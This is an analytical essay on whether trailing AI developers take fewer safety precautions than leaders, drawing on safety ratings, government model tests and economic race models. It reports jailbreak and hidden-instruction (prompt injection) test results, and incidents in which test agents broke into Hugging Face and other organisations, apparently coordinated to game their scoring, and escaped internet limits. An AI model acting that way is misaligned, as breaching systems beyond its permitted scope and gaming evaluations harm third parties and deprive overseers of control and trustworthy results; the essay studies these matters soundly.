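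Microsoft's framework scored 28% for its planned safeguards, a point more than Google's, but only 7% for identifying risks. Mistral and Z.ai promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not done so, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. The Future of Life Institute still credits Z.ai with some useful incident response arrangements and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how its models misbehave. It says Mistral's leaders play down the most serious risks.

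Both ratings mostly measure what companies publish. The institute says it can't check companies' claims and often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. The five companies that answered its survey hold the top five places. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and it dropped three places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but not answering can also lower a company's score, because the survey asks about matters outsiders rarely see, such as whistleblower protection, and answering it is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which reflects its policy views more than how careful it is.

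Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit the way it develops its models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models' parameters, so the objection is reasonable for measures that only work on a company's own servers, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published framework.

A different weakness of SaferAI's ratings is that SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score so that others can check it. The ratings also cover a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

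The followers look better when the grades depend on how models behave. In the index's "current harms" area, which draws heavily on standard safety tests, Z.ai and Alibaba got a C−, just below the C that OpenAI and Google got and well above Meta's D−. In risk assessment, which covers a company's own tests for dangerous abilities and the checks it allows outsiders to make, both Chinese companies got an F. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese law so that they would not penalise companies for working under binding rules instead of voluntary promises. The F grades therefore probably don't just reflect a misunderstanding of Chinese regulation, but they reflect testing and disclosure more than how the models treat users.

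### Tests of the models

Government testers avoid some of these problems by examining the models directly. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or document that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on this DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models.

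Ten months later, Z.ai's model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, both on their own and when combined with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 publicly known methods of hiding instructions worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new methods, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

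GLM-5.2's safeguards were much weaker when requests didn't state a criminal purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. In SaferAI's test, it refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two groups' results may differ because they worded their requests differently, which suggests that a criminal could get a lot of help by wording requests carefully.

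These results don't prove that Chinese developers as a whole have become more careful, because DeepSeek and Z.ai are different companies and CAISI changed its tests between the two evaluations. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro, it measured ability and cost but not safeguards, so the 94% figure covers only models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

CAISI has a clear interest in the outcome. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". But bias can't easily explain the GLM-5.2 report, because it contains several results in Z.ai's favour.

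How CAISI ran the models matters more. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own computers without extra filters, as someone with a private copy would. This is the right comparison for learning what criminals can get, but it is a less fair measure of the companies' effort, because Z.ai may add filters to its own online service. The test also understates the danger in one respect, because CAISI left each model's built-in refusals in place, and a criminal with a private copy can remove them.

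*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into a simulated network without active defenders. On average it reached step 17 of the 32-step break-in, and it completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the British and American institutes had switched off those companies' filters to measure full ability, so the figures don't compare safeguards.

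Much of the difference in these tests comes from the decision to publish a model's parameters, but followers do not have to publish them. Google keeps its best models closed when it trails, and even OpenAI has published an open-weight model. Some careless followers are also open-weight developers, but criticism of one group does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Hazards that leaders meet first

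The leader's model can do things nobody has prepared for. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic at first gave the model only to a small group of trusted organisations. That was a serious precaution, but no follower had yet built a model that would have required it.

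Leaders have also lost control of their models during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

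At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest of the tests took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models.

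Safeguards against criminal customers could not have prevented any of this, because the companies were using the models themselves, in some cases before release. A company whose models score best at refusing dangerous requests can therefore still have agents that attack other people's computers.

The novelty of the work only partly excuses these incidents. The scale of the agents' cooperation surprised outside observers, but leaving a test environment open to the internet was an ordinary mistake. The companies knew they were testing models' ability to break into computers, so they had every reason to check that the environment was isolated. On the other hand, we know about these events partly because OpenAI and Anthropic reported on them and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Published accounts of Chinese models describe no comparable break-in, perhaps because their agents are less capable,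 their developers run fewer such tests, or the developers have not disclosed what happened.

Leaders' promises have also become weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. In the index's existential safety category, which covers plans for controlling AI that equals or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and the six companies ranked below Google all got an F. Followers do worse here, but the leaders' grades are also poor, and the leaders are likely to need such plans first.

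### Whether followers use the leader's safety work

A follower's model could be safer than the leader's was at the same level of ability, because the follower can copy precautions others have already designed and the world has had time to prepare.

Copying precautions often takes little work. A leader may spend months working out how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If it publishes the method, a follower only needs to run the test. A company could also copy published safety frameworks almost paragraph by paragraph. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best provision any of the 12 companies had published on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

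If companies only had to copy each other's frameworks, the median would be much closer to 54%. Anthropic describes in detail a senior officer responsible for risk, but three other companies only mention a similar role, and the remaining eight frameworks have none. Seven of the 12 frameworks don't mention internal audits. A company can easily copy a paragraph about audits, but doing so commits it to paying auditors and perhaps to delaying a profitable release.

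The leaders don't copy the followers much either. Meta and xAI scored highest for describing step by step how a catastrophe might happen, with 41% and 31%. Anthropic scored 34% overall, although better examples existed for many of the criteria. Companies across the industry fail to borrow good ideas, so this counts against followers only to the extent that they had more to borrow.

There are some signs that followers learn. Meta's fuller framework is one, and GLM-5.2's resistance to hidden instructions may be another, although CAISI doesn't say how Z.ai achieved it. Z.ai is also the clearest example of a missed opportunity. CAISI notes that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published scores for coding but none for hacking ability, resistance to hidden instructions or safeguards. Public tests for hacking ability already existed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai indicated in late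 2025 that it was working on a plan for existential risks, but it still got an F in that area in the 2026 index.

The follower's second advantage is that others have had time to repair flaws, which does not depend on the follower's own conduct. When a leader's model finds thousands of flaws in common software, the owners of that software can start to repair them. If a follower reaches the same ability six months later, many of those flaws may be gone, so an equally capable model will do less damage. If the leader's model could exploit 1,000 flaws and the owners repair 700 before the follower catches up, only 300 remain. Even if the follower's safeguards are twice as likely to fail, its model creates less danger from those flaws than the leader's model did. The delay helps only if the leader shares its findings and people install the repairs, and hospitals are often slow to update their computers.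 It also does little against dangers that nobody can repair in six months, such as the risk that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon.

### How much danger for a given ability

To show that followers create more danger for the same ability, we would need to know how capable each model is and how much of that ability reaches people who would misuse it. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 gives part of the answer. On ExploitBench, a test that involves turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% and the preview version of Mythos 57.2%, both with their filters off. A rough formula for what an outsider can use is:

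**usable ability = test score × share that the safeguards let through**

GLM-5.2 never refused this kind of task, so an attacker could use its full 21.4%. GLM-5.2, the follower's weaker model, would be more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8 if Opus 4.8's safeguards blocked more than about 44% of the help the attacker wants (1 − 21.4 ÷ 38.1). If Anthropic offered Mythos to everyone, its safeguards would have to block more than 63% for GLM-5.2 to be more useful.

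We don't know what share of ability Anthropic's safeguards block. CAISI recorded how many messages the American models completed in such tasks before they stopped helping, which can't be converted into that share. The formula also treats half of a strong attack as equal to the whole of a weak one, which is often wrong. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI. For an attack that needs full control, a leader's model that let through one request in a hundred would be more useful to a criminal than Kimi K3 with no safeguards.

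A direct comparison of two equally capable models would avoid this problem. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come closest, since CAISI and AISI both found their hacking ability similar. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, which included Opus 4.6. That supports the view that followers take fewer precautions. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, which may not be equally capable in biology. CAISI also keeps the questions private, and the test did not check whether the answers were correct.

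The company ratings measure practices and disclosure, and nobody has shown how much a higher grade lowers the chance of a catastrophe. So Z.ai's score of 0.88 and Anthropic's 2.66 don't mean that Z.ai's model is three times as dangerous, or would be if the two models were equally capable.

The evidence on misuse therefore suggests that followers that publish their models' parameters take fewer precautions, but this is much less certain for followers that keep them private. For loss of control, we cannot make even a rough comparison. We would need to convert the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic into a rate, such as break-ins per million hours of testing, and have the same figure for DeepSeek or xAI. Otherwise, a company that runs few tests and reports nothing would look the safest.

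## Does a close follower make the leader take more risk?

If a rival is four months behind, a leading AI company that spends six extra months on safety tests will probably lose its lead, so it may test for two months instead. Part of the risk it takes would then come from how close the follower is, even if the follower copied nothing. Economists and political scientists have studied this possibility with mathematical models of races, but not all of the models give the same result.

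### Two teams that can see each other

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins the race. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

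Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.2 higher, and both teams know this. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the follower can match its score with a safety of 0.4 and win with slightly less. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower. Losing would be worth 0.3, because the leader's AI has a 0.6 chance of working and the follower values the leader's success half as much as its own. So the follower will choose a safety just below 0.4 and win.

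To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety until the follower would rather lose than do this. Write s for the leader's safety and A for its capability advantage. The follower can win with a safety just below s − A, which is also what winning is worth to it. Losing is worth s × (1 − enmity). The follower accepts losing if

**s × (1 − enmity) ≥ s − A**

which simplifies to s × enmity ≤ A. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses the highest safety that meets this condition:

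**leader's safety = capability advantage ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach it too, as a special case of a more general model, and add a formula for the follower's safety. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these figures:

| Leader's capability advantage | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
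|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The leader takes more risk when the follower is closer. Halving the enmity raises the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a follower with an enmity of 0.25 can maintain a safety level of 0.8.

The model's probabilities are only illustrations. It measures a team's advantage by how much safety the team could add before losing its lead, and nobody knows how to convert a four-month lead into that unit. The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. In AI, the lead changes every few weeks and a company that loses it can win it back, so the real pressure to take risks is probably weaker than in the model.

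### Who is responsible for the leader's shortcuts?

Only the leader's AI gets built in this model, and the leader chooses how safe to make it. But either team would take full precautions if it had no rival, so the 60% risk at an advantage of 0.2 arises only because they compete. The but-for test therefore assigns all 60 percentage points to each team, and the Shapley value assigns 30 to each.

Even if the leader and the follower contribute equally to the risk, they may not be equally to blame. The follower can be criticized for being willing to win with less safety than the leader, and perhaps for minding so much about losing, but not for being capable. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's, because the leader is trying to remove the follower's temptation to win with less safety. If the follower could accept losing, the leader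 could be more careful.

The leader could also let the follower win by committing to full safety, provided the follower believes it. If the leader's advantage is 0.2, the follower then wins with a safety just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. The leader is no worse off by its own values, because a 0.8 chance of a success it values at 0.5 is worth 0.4, the same as winning with a safety of 0.4. If the leader's advantage is 0.4, however, letting the follower win would double the chance of disaster from 20% to about 40% and leave the leader much worse off.

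Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this option. They look for a position in which neither team gains by changing only its own safety, and a leader that became careful on its own would lose to a follower with a safety of only 0.2. So in a very close race, "our rival forced us" is a good excuse only if the leader can't make a promise that the follower would believe. A leader with a comfortable advantage has less need of the excuse, because it can be fairly safe even without such a promise.

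### More teams and more information

With more than two teams, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and a high maximum means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know about capability | Maximum 2, two teams | Maximum 2, five teams | Maximum 4, two teams | Maximum 4, five teams |
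|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. If everyone's capability is public, a larger field makes it more likely that some team is close behind the leader. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the strongest team in a field of five is rarely weak.

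*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. A follower may therefore add to the danger by joining the race, even if another company is closer to the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities. A team can't react to a close rival without knowing the rival is close. The race is usually most dangerous when all capabilities are public, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if skill matters little and enmity is low. For example, with two teams and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

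AI companies fall between the last two rows of the table. They can test each other's released models within hours, but they can only guess what their rivals are keeping in-house.

### When the follower gambles

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their model, two states race for a military technology, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance matters. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77% of the time if it is 6, and practically always if it is very high. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so both sides are more careful. Luck also changes the finding about information. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6.

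In their model, too, a visible, narrow gap is dangerous. A wide gap is safe if both sides can see it, because the laggard knows it can't win and stops trying. But when capabilities are secret, a state that thinks it is far behind may take large risks. Their example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, perhaps hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows that a state may speed up because of a lead that doesn't exist. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it concerns how many missiles the Americans built, not what precautions they dropped.

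Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser still builds something. This is closer to AI, where followers release their models whether or not they ever take the lead. When the loser's precautions count too, each side bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness, and both become less careful. If neither side knows its capability, the enmity is 0.5, and the winner and loser affect the total risk equally, each side chooses a safety level 25% lower than it would if only the winner's safety mattered.

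*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race in which a wide gap can be more dangerous than a tie if the laggard would use its technology too early. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and at any time each can wait or try to use it. A state can use a weaker version that it understands well or the most powerful version it can build, which is riskier. A laggard that can build only the weak version doesn't understand it well yet, so using it is dangerous. Once the laggard has caught up, it can use an equally powerful version with less risk.

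Whether the laggard will do this depends on how much it minds losing and how well the weak version works. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. Using its weak version gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of achieving nothing and then losing. Following Stafford and colleagues, let winning be worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing minus the enmity, which is how much the laggard minds losing. If the enmity is 0.9, waiting is worth −0.9 and trying is worth −0.1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.64, so the laggard gambles. If the enmity is 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and trying is worth −0.22, so it waits. A laggard whose weak version has almost no chance of winning also waits, even if it hates its rival.

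The leader may then take more risk too, because it wants to win before the laggard causes a disaster. The laggard is more to blame here than in Armstrong and colleagues' race, because it takes a risk itself rather than only threatening to take one.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how a trailing competitor can win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the less capable team can win only by overtaking the leader before anyone finishes, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model, it can win immediately with an inferior product. AI followers can release weaker AI models at once, but a weaker model rarely beats a better one. That makes an early release less attractive to a company than to a state with a new weapon, though a company running out of money might still try it.

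Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, where the enmity is 0.3, neither side uses the most powerful version if each attempt carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If research reduces this risk to just under 17%, both sides use it at every stage, and the total risk is higher than before. A leader that shares a partial safety improvement could have this effect on its followers. But if the rivals would use the most powerful version anyway, making it safer always helps.

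### When companies can react to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether two profit-seeking companies could slow down without a government forcing them to, as Amodei and other company heads had proposed that September. In their model, unlike those discussed so far, no company can end the race by winning it. Each company can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves steadily, but more slowly than a company can advance at full speed. Danger arises when the best AI model gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

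When the danger from racing is low, the companies always race. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, because even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by pausing for a while. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or slowing down can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

In their example of this middle range, the leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the safe limit, and the follower's is 0.10. If the leader expects the follower to catch up and then keep to the safe limit, it slows down immediately and both stay safe. If it expects the follower to race whatever happens, it races from the start. That earns it 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down until the follower catches up and then racing. The gap and the danger are the same in both cases,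 so the leader races because of its belief about the follower.

In this model, a close follower can even make the leader more willing to wait. The leader gives up its advantage when it waits for the follower, so it has less to lose when that advantage is small. This doesn't happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the teams never get a chance to reward each other for restraint.

Secrecy makes a single race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it makes cooperation harder when companies compete repeatedly. Fudenberg and Koh assume in one version of their model that companies keep new AI models private for a fixed time before releasing them. A company that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a larger lead before its rival notices, so in the middle range, slowing down remains stable only if the delay is short enough. AI companies release new models every few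 months, so their situation seems closer to repeated competition than to a single race.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats the follower's AI model as a separate source of catastrophe, with its own safety knowledge. A lead is usually measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the paper distinguishes this from how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. If a follower advances at half the leader's speed and is now where the leader was four months ago, the leader could stop for eight months before the follower caught up. A follower can therefore look close on the usual measure and still leave the leader plenty of time for safety work. The paper assumes that the follower is less safe, so it is not evidence that real followers are.

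*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much gloomier model, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Suppose each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, which is 10% likely whoever deploys first. Each player expects to lose 100 either way, so only the prize affects its decision. This assumes that the rival will go ahead with the same risk if the player waits. If going first makes a catastrophe more likely than waiting does, the expected losses no longer cancel. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a related objection, that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a player can't treat the opponents' decisions as fixed.

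### People playing a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, move one and a half steps and get a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

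The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but the 60% and 90% groups behaved alike. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times higher after an opponent's unsafe choice. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced those odds by about a quarter. This suggests that leaders take more risk when their lead is smaller, as Armstrong and colleagues predict, and that people who are behind gamble, as Stafford and colleagues predict.

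Being ahead had a barely significant effect in one version of the analysis and no significant effect in another, and the effect didn't appear among players who had just made an unsafe choice. The effect of the opponent's choice was more robust. But a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their unsafe choices endanger everyone.

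### What companies have done

Several AI companies have hurried because of a rival, and in some cases this reportedly cut into safety work. ChatGPT is an early example. According to Kevin Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* in the New York Times (2023), OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023. In mid-November 2022, its managers told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model within about two weeks, partly because some of them feared that rivals would release chatbots first. OpenAI was probably well ahead, but it didn't know what its rivals were about to do.

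Google then rushed to catch up. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that in March 2023 Jen Gennai, the head of Google's responsible innovation group, overruled her team's assessment that the chatbot Bard was not ready. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone and that senior managers had approved a limited, experimental launch. Google was not far behind in what it could build, so it resembles the capable, frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model more than a hopeless one.

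The clearest case of shortened testing is OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In September the Wall Street Journal linked the date to Google, whose annual developer conference began on 14 May, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Both accounts relied heavily on unnamed people. If they are right, Google's only part in the rush was holding its conference, and the blame belongs to OpenAI. OpenAI had already lost the lead to Anthropic by then, so it was trying to regain the lead rather than protect it.

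The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, though some testers had been given six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations could be true, and shorter testing is not necessarily worse if automation does the same checks faster.

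Other changes to release dates had little to do with safety. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had already said in December that it would come out around then. In December 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought forward GPT-5.2 in response to Google's Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the model had been in preparation for months and that the rivalry was not why it came out that week. The report was about the release date, not shorter safety tests.

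These cases probably make rushed testing look more common than it is, because unhappy employees talk to journalists about it, while nobody reports that a company took the time it had planned. But companies rarely admit that a rival made them hurry, so some cases may never have become public. It is also hard to separate the effect of rivals from other pressures, such as investors and revenue.

Companies have sometimes delayed releases despite competition. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, while Google was rushing to produce a chatbot. This fits the idea that a large lead allows more caution, although OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out during those months. A later delay fits the idea less well. On 11 July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight model for a second time to run more safety tests, saying that nobody can take back a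 model's parameters after publishing them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight rival, the same day, but OpenAI still waited until 5 August.

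## Is leading excused if someone less careful would lead instead?

A leading AI company can admit its lead speeds up its rivals and still say it was right to lead, because a less careful company would otherwise be in front. Anthropic has argued this in the most detail, and OpenAI and Google have made similar arguments. The argument combines claims about safety research, influence on others and keeping worse actors from leading. Some of these claims support being near the front but not being first.

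### Research that needs the best models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a safety-focused company has to work with large models because they behave differently from small ones, sometimes unpredictably. The most serious dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods also fail on weak models. Constitutional AI, for example, needs a fairly capable model because the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them could show this convincingly. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside the company, warns that Anthropic's safety work would suffer if it ran short of computing power or missed a major technical advance.

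Anthropic acknowledged this conflict in 2023, when it wrote that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier". The second concern is a good reason not to fall years behind, but it doesn't justify leading, because a company three months behind can study almost everything the leader can.

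Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work (research on making models act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, releasing weak models early did little harm at the time. But the money and rivalry those releases attracted have persisted, and they now shorten the time for alignment work that he wants to extend.

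### Influence on rivals and governments

Amodei intends his "race to the top" to work through example and market pressure. He expects other companies to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and expects published risk analyses to help the public oversee the industry. He also says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

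Mowshowitz likes this but sees a weakness. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whatever they think, so rivals may get a false impression of what attracts staff. The only evidence that the method works is Amodei's account.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. They may have been following Anthropic in a race to the top, but the British government had also asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. *Two Anthropics* makes the general point that shared pressure from regulators could explain why rivals' frameworks resemble Anthropic's.

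A more recent case is easier to trace. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman soon promised OpenAI would do the same. Given the timing, Anthropic's promise probably prompted OpenAI's, but OpenAI also had another reason to accept outside scrutiny, because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before.

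Influence on governments is harder to judge. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to be more open about risks. But in 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, criticised the New York bill, saying it might impose fines of millions of dollars for minor violations and endanger smaller companies. The bill's author answered that it covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Anthropic clearly had a voice in the debate, but it is unclear whether it made the law stronger. Despite its position at the front, Anthropic did not persuade President Trump, who rejected the proposed slowdown, or the Chinese government, which Alberto says dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

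### Keeping worse actors from leading

Anthropic worries about both careless companies and authoritarian governments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest safeguards "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

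Saying that the least careful developers would "set the pace" if Anthropic paused confuses speed with care. The next most capable developer would set the pace, and it might be fairly careful. The developers with the weakest protections would matter most to criminals looking for a model that refuses nothing, but those criminals already have such models while Anthropic leads.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that democracies should hold a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would use the best models for surveillance, repression and war. It says that if a Chinese company had built a model as strong as Mythos first, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a tool that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Anthropic also expects a close race to make American companies test less and governments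 regulate less. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei asserts more than demonstrates the danger of a Chinese lead. He asks which abilities the lead would have to cover, and how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military dominance when factories, energy, alliances and engineers matter too. Anthropic says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line, and if there is no finish line, being briefly ahead matters less.

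### What OpenAI and Google say

OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology changes society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. To limit racing, it also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded to focus on safety.

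In February 2023 Altman also argued that going faster early could be safer. If companies wait while the world's supply of computer chips grows, the first company to use all those chips may make a sudden leap that nobody is ready for. Starting sooner would spread the change over more time. The argument holds only if the supply of chips doesn't depend much on how fast AI advances. OpenAI's progress has persuaded investors to pay for far more chips, and in January 2025 the company announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres with its partners.

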